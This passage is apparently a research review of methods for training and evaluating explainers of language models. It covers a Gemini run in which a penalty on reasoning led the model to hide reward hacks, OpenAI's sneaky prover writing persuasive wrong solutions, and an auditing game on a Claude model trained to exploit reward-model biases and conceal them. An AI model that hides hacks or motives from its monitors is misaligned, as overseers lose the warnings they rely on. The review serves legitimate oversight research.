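BiasQA gives clearer evidence of a growing dependence on the cue. The share of stereotypical answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4% when the prompt named the profession, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% when it didn't. The effect of naming the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 percentage points, while acknowledgments rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

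The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this preference for plausible over faithful explanations "faithfulness bias". It reports that faithfulness is difficult to restore once training has reduced it. Fine-tuning, giving examples in the prompt and editing activations improved it only marginally, and the gains did not carry over to other benchmarks.

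### A penalty on written reasoning

Google encountered a similar problem when a penalty for reward hacks mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Reward hacks are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that only passes the tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) details the run, and Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) presents Google's approach to safety for its new model.

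Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

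By a rough calculation, the penalty did little to discourage hacking. If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there are 126 at the end. Silent hacks rise from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed hacks fall from about 89 to 80. That is a drop of only a tenth, much smaller than the drop in words about hacking, so the model may have used fewer such words even when it still mentioned a hack.

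Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The case for restraint is weaker for an explanation that a model writes after its answer. If $x$ is the request, $r$ the reasoning, $y$ the answer and $z$ a later explanation, the model generates text in one of two orders:

$$p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)\qquad\text{or}\qquad p(y\mid x)\,p(z\mid x,y)$$

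When the reasoning comes before the answer, the answer depends on it. A model may need to write out the steps of a difficult hack to carry it out, so its reasoning can reveal the hack even if no one has trained the model to be candid. Penalizing this text encourages the model to find hacks it can carry out without writing about them, so anyone monitoring the reasoning loses a useful warning.

In the second order, the answer is already fixed when the model writes $z$, so training on $z$ puts less of this warning at risk. But the model also doesn't need $z$ to produce the answer, so $z$ may never have reliably described how it did so. Training on $z$ can still affect later answers if the same parameters produce both $z$ and the answers.

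In Ferreira and colleagues' study, the model writes its explanations before it answers, so they are of the first kind. The results may therefore combine changes in what the model does with changes in what it reports.

### Training for solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used a judge for a different purpose, to make solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a large model, the prover, writes solutions to grade-school math problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether each one is correct. The verifier stands in for a person who can't solve the problems as well as the prover can.

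The same prover should write correct solutions that convince the verifier in its helpful role, and convincing solutions with wrong answers in its "sneaky" role. Each round first trains a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using data that includes solutions from earlier provers, and then trains the prover against that verifier.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the batch. In the version that worked best, the helpful prover's reward is

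$$r=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer is right}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer is wrong}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The sneaky prover gets the same reward with "right" and "wrong" swapped. The helpful prover earns −1 for a correct solution with a below-average score and −0.8 for a wrong solution with $V'=0.8$, so it can lose more by being hard to follow than by being wrong.

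Sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one, about a lemonade sale, rambled about the seller's motives. A later one correctly set up a problem about painting rooms but calculated 1150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it included the cost of four gallons of paint instead of three.

To see whether people also found the helpful solutions easier to check, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the model's had been before training, and far more of them were correct.

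The prover still solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. The paper calls this gap a legibility tax. The prover trained only for correctness solved each problem in several ways and later wrote largely unintelligible text. Contractors became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions.

A third version of the training, the closest to ordinary training against a judge, rewarded only the verifier's score. The prover often learned to write wrong solutions that scored well, and the researchers ended a round when its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally made it harder to fool. However, a small pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. The pilot had design flaws, so this is weak evidence that the method failed.

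None of these rewards compares a solution with the computation that produced it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explainability, which concerns how a model reasoned, from legibility, which concerns whether someone can check its solution. If a model refused a request about mixing bleach and ammonia because of two keywords, a clear argument that the mixture gives off a poisonous gas would still be legible and correct.

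They also suggest avoiding the loss of accuracy by letting one model reason freely and training a second to turn its reasoning into a justification that people can check. They worry that pressure on the original reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions, and this setup would remove that pressure. But the second model would need its own check for faithfulness, or it could write a sound justification that the first model never used.

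### Evidence about what drove the answer

Ferreira and colleagues tried to remove the reward model's blind spot by telling it when the cue seemed to have changed the answer. For each response, they also sampled a response to the same prompt without the cue. If the answers differed, they added the disclaimer "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK" to the original response before the reward model scored it. For BiasQA, they instead added an admission of using stereotypes. A stricter version added the disclaimer only if the original answer was correct (or, in BiasQA, stereotypical) and the answer without the cue was not.

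They then trained models on the resulting scores with direct preference optimization. The table shows how often the trained models relied on the cue without acknowledging it, based on the majority answer among 16 samples. The two reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, come from the same developer:

| What the reward model saw | Math Book, Gemma | Math Book, Llama | BiasQA, Gemma | BiasQA, Llama |
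|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 27.2% | 27.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Prompt and response | 33.9% | 34.0% | 25.0% | 9.8% |
| Disclaimer if the answer changed | 35.2% | 33.6% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Disclaimer under the stricter rule | 32.5% | 31.6% | 11.7% | 3.9% |

The evidence helped much more with stereotypes than with copied solutions. Without the evidence, training increased unacknowledged reliance in three of the four cases. On Math Book, the rate was higher after training than before, even with the stricter rule.

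The disclaimers worked better for choosing among 16 responses than for training. With the Gemma reward model, the stricter rule closed 41% of the gap between answers with and without the cue on Math Book and 71% on BiasQA. The simpler rule closed 9% and 32%, respectively. A control that added the disclaimer to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from the evidence, not the wording.

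But the evidence mainly discourages using the cue, not hiding it. Suppose a right answer earns $a$, a visible admission costs $b$, and the model is right with probability $p_1$ if it uses the cue and $p_0$ if it doesn't. Let $d$ be the probability that the experiment exposes the use of the cue. Leaving out false alarms, the expected rewards are:

| What the model does | Without disclaimers | With disclaimers |
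|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem itself | $ap_0$ | $ap_0$ |
| Uses the cue and says so | $ap_1-b$ | $ap_1-b$ |
| Uses the cue silently | $ap_1$ | $ap_1-bd$ |

Because $d$ can't exceed 1, admitting never earns more than staying silent. Solving the problem without help becomes the best choice when $bd$ exceeds $a(p_1-p_0)$. With accuracies of 75% and 56% and $d=0.5$, the penalty $b$ must be larger than $0.38a$.

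The results for choosing among 16 responses to Math Book fit this account. Under the stricter rule, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 87.5%, which suggests less reliance on the solution, while acknowledgments barely changed, from 1.7% to 1.8%. Acknowledgments did increase in some cases, such as on BiasQA, where training with the Gemma reward model and the simpler rule raised them from 7.2% to 19.0%. The disclaimer reduces the advantage of not mentioning the cue, so responses that admit using it should lose fewer comparisons.

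A reward for honest explanations should encourage a model to admit what influenced it. The reward that Cheah and colleagues use does this without penalizing the influence itself, so it suits an auditor who wants to know about a fault more than a developer who wants to remove it.

A single comparison can also give the wrong result. If a model ignores the profession and chooses each pronoun at random, its two answers will differ half the time, so the simpler rule will wrongly flag it in half of the cases. The stricter rule will wrongly flag it in a quarter, but it requires the developers to know which answer the cue makes more likely. They also have to know what the cue is and be able to remove it cleanly.

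### What other safeguards can prevent

Averaging scores from several judges limits how much an explainer can gain by exploiting the peculiarities of one. Suppose each score is the sum of an explanation's real quality, an error $c$ that all judges share and an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $k$ scores reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ but leaves $c$ unchanged. With eight judges and $\sigma=2$, that standard deviation falls to 0.71.

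Ferreira and colleagues' results include both kinds of error. On BiasQA, the Gemma reward model increased unacknowledged reliance and the Llama reward model reduced it, so combining them might have helped. On Math Book, both raised it to about 34%, so averaging them would probably have done the same.

Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compared several judges on 16 outputs and found agreement of 0.75 and 0.65, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that the rubric is clear, but every judge read the same text and none had evidence about the computation. Self-CTRL's eight jurors could check more because they saw the model's real responses. The baseline whose judge did not see those responses was much less consistent with its own behavior.

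A KL penalty discourages gibberish and strange phrases that happen to score well, but only if it is strong enough. Kirchner and colleagues used the same small penalty in all their runs, and the output of the prover trained only for correctness still became unintelligible.

The penalty is no obstacle to concealment if the reference model already conceals. Choosing the best of 16 responses changes the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of at most

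$$\log 16-\tfrac{15}{16}\approx 1.84.$$

At the $\beta$ of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the KL penalty for this would be about 0.07 for a whole response. Yet the same choice nearly tripled the profession's effect in BiasQA.

Hidden evidence consists of test results available to the judge but not to the explainer. If the explainer's input revealed that the judge would check only the crossword clue and the brand names, the explainer could write an explanation that covered only those two messages. Drawing new messages for each explanation prevents this, but the tests can still easily miss rare exceptions. A rule that is wrong about 2% of messages passes 50 random tests with probability $0.98^{50}\approx0.36$, and 200 tests with probability about 0.02.

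Training can change what the evidence measures even when the evidence is hidden. A target model that shares parameters with its explainer can learn to behave as its explanation predicts, as in Self-CTRL's behavior training. An explainer can also change the units that a reward counts, as Dingeto's verbalizer did when it merged its sentences instead of making more grounded claims.

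## Tests that compare differently trained explainers

Most experiments on explainers test one objective on tasks that its developers chose, so their scores can't show which objective works better. Two studies from 2026 gave differently trained explainers the same task. In one, NLAs helped an auditor uncover a model's hidden motive, but SAEs did not. In the other, none of the explainers tested (NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles) helped predict how a model would respond to an edited prompt.

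### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted a game in which an auditor investigates a model trained to have a hidden motive. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that does whatever it believes reward models will score highly. Its developers first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and others are harmful, such as avoiding telling users to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

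The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know the paper that introduced the game. It could talk to the target and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the target's training data. It then had to report the root cause of the target's behavior and as many individual quirks as it could find. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won if it established that the target knew its preferences were documented errors of reward models. It could do this by naming the invented study, finding training documents that describe the errors, or showing internal evidence that the target classed its own behavior this way. Two researchers adjusted the grading instructions until Opus's grades matched their own on 22 reports, then left the instructions unchanged.

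In an earlier version of the game, auditors could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed when the SAE was trained without the synthetic documents. The SAE might therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text. To rule this out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the NLA and the SAE on generic text, at the same layer.

Without access to training data, auditors with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The benefit depended on which training data the auditor could search:

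| Training data available | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only, including the synthetic documents | No gain, since search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All training data | More wins | No reliable gain |

Auditors did better with the pretraining text alone than with all the data. With only that text, they often searched for "reward model" and found the synthetic documents almost immediately. When they had all the data, they mostly searched the later training data because they expected the problem to come from it. Some of the NLA's benefit in that condition may therefore have arisen because its explanations gave auditors a better search term.

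In a typical win without training data, the auditor got the target to show a quirk, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and ran the NLA on the response. Some explanations described the behavior as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model bias, so its features showed the quirk but not the cause.

NLAs did not significantly increase the number of quirks that auditors found. An auditor can find the chocolate quirk without an NLA by asking for a recipe, and an explanation of that response won't necessarily mention how the target handles medical questions. But all the quirks share one cause, so a single explanation that mentions that cause can be enough for the auditor to win.

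The verbalizer might have detected only chocolate in the activation and added the connection to reward models from its own knowledge. Its training text didn't include the invented study, but it began as a copy of the target, which had learned about the study. A result from another layer counts against this explanation. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific preferences but not reward models. If those verbalizers also began as copies of the target, they had the same knowledge, so the difference probably came from the activations.

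The auditor still failed at least 85% of the time without access to the training data. The result is good evidence that an NLA can uncover a motive that neither conversation nor an SAE reliably reveals, but it comes from one target with one implanted motive, in a game that Anthropic calls a toy model of misalignment.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests the tools on behavior that nobody implanted. Its pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behavior and edits the prompt to find out what causes it. Adam Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles.

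One case concerns a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, part of an animation script that a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. `randomNum(10, 2)` therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually claimed that it returns 2 to 9. The pipeline has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
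2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior, here the wrong range. It also writes a yes/no question that detects the behavior in a single response. Another model applies this question to every response, and it found the error in 26 of 30.
3. An Opus agent edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses for each edit and measures how the rate changes. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` reduced the error to one response in 30.
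4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, which was that Gemma relied on the names `max` and `min` instead of following the arithmetic.

Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the agent's explanations to be partly wrong, so they take the test's labels from the measured rates. Each test item claims that a certain edit would change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They leave out edits with changes in between. Applied to four of the edits to the `randomNum` prompt, these thresholds give the following labels:

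| Edit | Error rate, originally 87% | Change in points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters to `a` and `b` | 3% | −83 | True |
| Rename them to `upper` and `lower` | 57% | −30 | Left out |
| Add a comment that explains what they do | 73% | −13 | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 | False |

The gap between the thresholds reduces errors from sampling. With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the standard error of a measured change can reach about 13 points, so an edit with a measured change of 30 points could easily belong on either side of the gap. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent thought each edit worth testing.

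The test measures uplift. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, receives the transcript and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In other runs, it can call one of the tools up to five times. Depending on the tool, it can ask an activation oracle questions about part of the transcript, or choose up to 32 tokens per call and get NLA explanations or labeled SAE features for them. It can't edit the prompt or the activations, since that would let it run the experiment or something close to it.

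None of the tools improved the predictions. These are the AUC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing gives 0.5:

| What the predictor used | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, for a target that reasons before answering, and for a larger set of 4,433 claims without quality filters. More tool calls and more tokens per call did not help either. Claude Fable 5 optimized the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this also produced no uplift.

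The tools did affect the predictor's answers. NLA explanations changed Opus's yes/no prediction on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually toward "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

### Concepts without the connection between them

Each true claim involves a feature of the prompt, a behavior and a causal connection between them. The tools' outputs almost always described the feature and the behavior, but rarely the connection. Opus 4.8 checked the NLA explanations that the predictor had selected for 479 true claims and found the cause explicitly stated for only three (0.6%). Including the explanations of every other token in the transcripts raised this to 1.2%, so choosing better tokens would hardly have helped.

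Weaker hints were common but barely improved the predictions. A second judge, which didn't know the labels, found some support for the proposed connection in the NLA explanations for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The hints alone predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript-based predictor on the same claims. Adding the hints to that predictor's predictions improved the AUC by only 0.001.

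In an example from an earlier run, a related concept misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA explanations mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor attributed Gemma's choice to xQc's fame. It lowered its probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default eliminated the behavior.

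In another case, the NLA helped. Gemma explained the expression `*&a5`, in code recovered from a compiled program, as a trick to prevent compiler optimizations, when it is actually a side effect of the recovery process. The NLA explanations included the idea about optimization but didn't mention recovered code. From this, the predictor correctly inferred that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding code, and the probability it gave to that outcome rose from 0.25 to 0.72. Even here, the predictor had to work out the connection itself, partly from what the explanations left out.

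### Training on the same experiments

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They trained a target model to answer yes or no when shown its own transcript and one claim. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus. Qwen3.5-397B trained on about 40,000 claims from its own investigations, so it couldn't be learning from a stronger investigator.

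Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including ones based on simulated safety-test conversations, a source they had not trained on. Their AUC scores came within 0.03 of those of Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also improved on planted hints, although the training did not target them. The table shows how often each model answered that removing the hint would change its answer:

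| Model and type of hint | When the hint mattered, before → after training | When it didn't matter, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the user's moral opinion | 100% → 82% | 100% → 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, a cue in an exam question | 99% → 83% | 99% → 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, the user's moral opinion | 0% → 11% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, a cue in an exam question | 19% → 45% | 1% → 1% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one usually answered no. Training made the small model's answers much more informative on moral opinions. The large model still missed most of the opinions that had influenced it, but its AUC improved more than these yes/no rates suggest.

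This is broader generalization than Hase and Potts found, since their training on planted cues barely helped with ordinary questions. But Hase and Potts trained a model to write reasoning that makes its answer predictable when it doesn't know which change is coming, while CHIVE's yes/no questions specify both the edit and the behavior.

A model that can only answer such questions is of limited use, because anyone who can run it can make the edit instead. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained a second version of each model to explain its behavior without being given a possible cause. The training targets were CHIVE's full reports, which list causes, the experiments that support them and rejected alternatives. The results were mixed:

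- **Planted hints:** When asked why it gave an answer, Qwen3.5-397B correctly included or left out the hint 68% of the time, up from 59%. The Opus reference reached 64%. Qwen3-8B did not improve. It learned to blame the user's moral opinion in over 80% of cases, whether or not the opinion had mattered.
- **New investigations:** Five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the effects of edits with and without the explanations. Explanations from the untrained models gave no uplift. Those from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

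The trained models very confidently proposed specific experiments and were often wrong about the results. Suppose a simulator always follows the explanation, which implies the right prediction 70% of the time. A simulator that would be right 60% of the time without it gains 10 percentage points, while one that would be right 80% of the time loses 10. A developer who tested only the weaker simulator would therefore conclude that the training had worked.

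Karvonen and colleagues also found that when a case had a single clear trigger, such as a particular phrase, all the trained models became better at naming it. The researchers consider this result preliminary because the same pipeline produced both the training targets and the reference answers. The loss also rewards imitation of whole reports, including their style and any mistaken causes, whereas a yes/no label depends only on a measured change.

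The yes/no training gave no sign that a model has privileged access to its own workings. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each trained on claims about itself and about the other model, and each predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Li, Guo and colleagues had found an advantage for self-explanation with the same two models, but on the narrower task of predicting the effect of a hint.

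*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) does find such an advantage. It trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior in a separate "observer" role. The observer detected behavior such as sycophancy, lies and reward hacking with an average AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle and 0.828 for another model that read the transcript. Two larger models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647. But both scored far below the transcript reader, which had no such training, so the lack of shared weights probably isn't the only reason for their low scores.

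The study then used CHIVE's method to generate questions for reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate probabilities. Training on these and multiple-choice questions raised the observer's AUC when it reasoned before answering from 0.719 to 0.823, about the same as that of a transcript reader that also reasoned. The observer still scored highest when it answered immediately.

### Why the two tests disagree

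The auditing game and CHIVE differ in what caused the behavior. In the auditing game, the cause is a narrowly trained quirk, which can leave unusual content in the activations, so an auditor can look for concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. For example, "reward model bias" stands out when the user has only asked for an omelette. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the same strategy can recover the hidden word of a model trained to keep it secret. But in CHIVE's `randomNum` case, the cause is a pair of parameter names in the prompt, so an explanation that mentions them looks like an ordinary description of the code.

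The tests also require different kinds of knowledge. In the game, the auditor wins by finding a fact that the target has learned, and the researchers know from the training how this fact relates to the quirks. CHIVE tests for a causal relation, which depends on what the model would do with a different prompt. The activation on the original prompt needn't contain that information. In the bleach example, it could contain "bleach", "ammonia" and "about to refuse" whether or not removing "ammonia" would prevent the refusal.

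Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on a similar question about cause. They prompted Qwen3-8B with 30 questions that each had a black square beside the correct option, followed by one with a square beside a wrong option. When Qwen chose a wrong answer, a judge used the NLA's explanation to estimate whether the square had caused the mistake. Scores improved only during the first 100 training steps, and changes to the NLA's inputs made no clear difference. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues leave open the possibility that the information is present but current tools don't extract it.

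How much the transcript reveals also matters. In CHIVE, Opus had an AUC of 0.814 without any tool, because the claim already names a possible cause and a capable reader can often judge it from the transcript. The auditor in the game had to identify the cause on its own, and rarely could without an NLA.

An NLA can reveal information that a weak reader would miss in the text, though a stronger reader may not need it. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a prose passage or an essayist's native language. Qwen was almost always more accurate when given NLA explanations of its own activations than when given the text. Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with the explanations.

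Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, including the planned rhyme and the replies in Russian. They described each behavior without its cause and asked two older Claude models for possible explanations. For every case, the first three guesses included the cause the NLA had suggested in at least 60% of attempts. But guessing a cause is easier than knowing which guess is right, and an NLA can still help find unusual transcripts.

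Misleading explanations also do more harm in CHIVE, because the predictor can't check them and they directly lower its score. The auditor can check an explanation by talking to the target, and an explanation that helps only occasionally can still produce a win.

A clearer comparison would vary these conditions independently. Researchers could, for example, implant the keyword rule in a model and ask CHIVE's questions about the model's refusals. If NLAs gave uplift, the difference between the tests would depend mainly on whether the behavior was implanted. If they still gave none, the causal form of the question would be a more likely reason.

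### Why neither test isolates the objective

It would be tempting to conclude from the auditing game that reconstruction through text is a better objective than reconstruction through features. But the NLA and the SAE differed in much more than their objectives, and so did the tools in CHIVE:

| Confound | Auditing game | CHIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both tools trained on generic text, but the verbalizer began with the target's knowledge of the invented study | Existing tools, each with its own training data |
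| Model size | The verbalizer is a full language model, while the SAE is a small network | The same difference, and oracles are also full language models |
| Output format | Written passages or labeled features | Written passages, labeled features or answers to the predictor's questions |
| Warm start | Claude's summaries for the NLA and none for the SAE | Claude's summaries for the NLAs only |

The output format could matter a great deal in the game, where a report wins by identifying a specific idea. A written explanation can name that idea even if no single feature represents it. In CHIVE, an oracle's usefulness depends partly on how well the predictor words its questions. The tools for Qwen3-8B may also describe different stages of processing, since the SAE uses layer 18 and Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA uses layer 24.

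An explainer's warm start and training questions can change its results even when the objective stays the same. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner changed only the warm start. The resulting NLA reconstructed almost as well, but nearly all of its claims were false. Bauer and colleagues improved an oracle by changing its training questions. They also found that the oracle needed about 20 activations to match a model that read only the text.

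Two experiments come closer to isolating the effect of a training objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of Opus 4.6 to answer the same questions about activations. Starting from an NLA always worked better than starting from the ordinary model, but a model that had learned to reproduce the preceding text was often as good and took less compute to train. Starting from an NLA that had completed only its warm start sometimes worked better than starting from later stages of its training, so the reconstruction reward may add little to question answering.

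Bazzani and Mossing took three finished NLAs and trained them for 50 more steps with an extra reward from a judge. The judge checked claims against the source text and predictions against four continuations generated by the target. This made the claims substantially more accurate, with no meaningful loss on most tests, although the NLAs became worse at reporting concepts injected into the activations. When they used the judge's reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. One described an announcement from a Korean language program only as an "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". The comparison isolates the effect of the reward fairly well because the architecture, data and starting point were the same, but it lacks a control trained for 50 more steps without the judge.

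### A comparison that changes only the reward

A controlled experiment would begin with one target model, one layer and one warm-started explainer. Researchers would make identical copies of this explainer and give every copy the same inputs: an activation, the request and the target's answer. Each copy would write explanations of the same maximum length and train for the same number of steps. The copies would differ only in their reward:

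- the negative reconstruction error for the activation
- a receiver's accuracy in predicting the target's response to a hidden, edited prompt
- the rating of a reward model fitted to human judgments
- the rating of a language model judge with a fixed set of evidence

GRPO divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group, so differences in scale between the rewards would mostly cancel out. The same KL penalty coefficient could still let one explainer drift much further from ordinary language than another, so the researchers should also compare versions with equal drift. They should train another copy on random rewards to measure how much the explanations change without a useful signal.

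Every explainer would then be evaluated on every test, using receivers that weren't trained with any of the explainers. The tests should measure whether the explanations' claims are true of the source text, whether the explanations reveal implanted facts, and whether they improve predictions about both implanted and natural behavior. The tests should also include a weak and a strong receiver, since CHIVE's explanations had opposite effects on the two.

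CHIVE's set of 1,294 claims is large enough for such a test. If accuracy is around 75%, the difference between two explainers has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, even without comparing them claim by claim. Chance differences between training runs would add to this error, so each reward needs several runs. The experiment should also be repeated with a different warm start, because a ranking that holds only for explainers that began by imitating Claude's summaries might be due more to the summaries than to the rewards.
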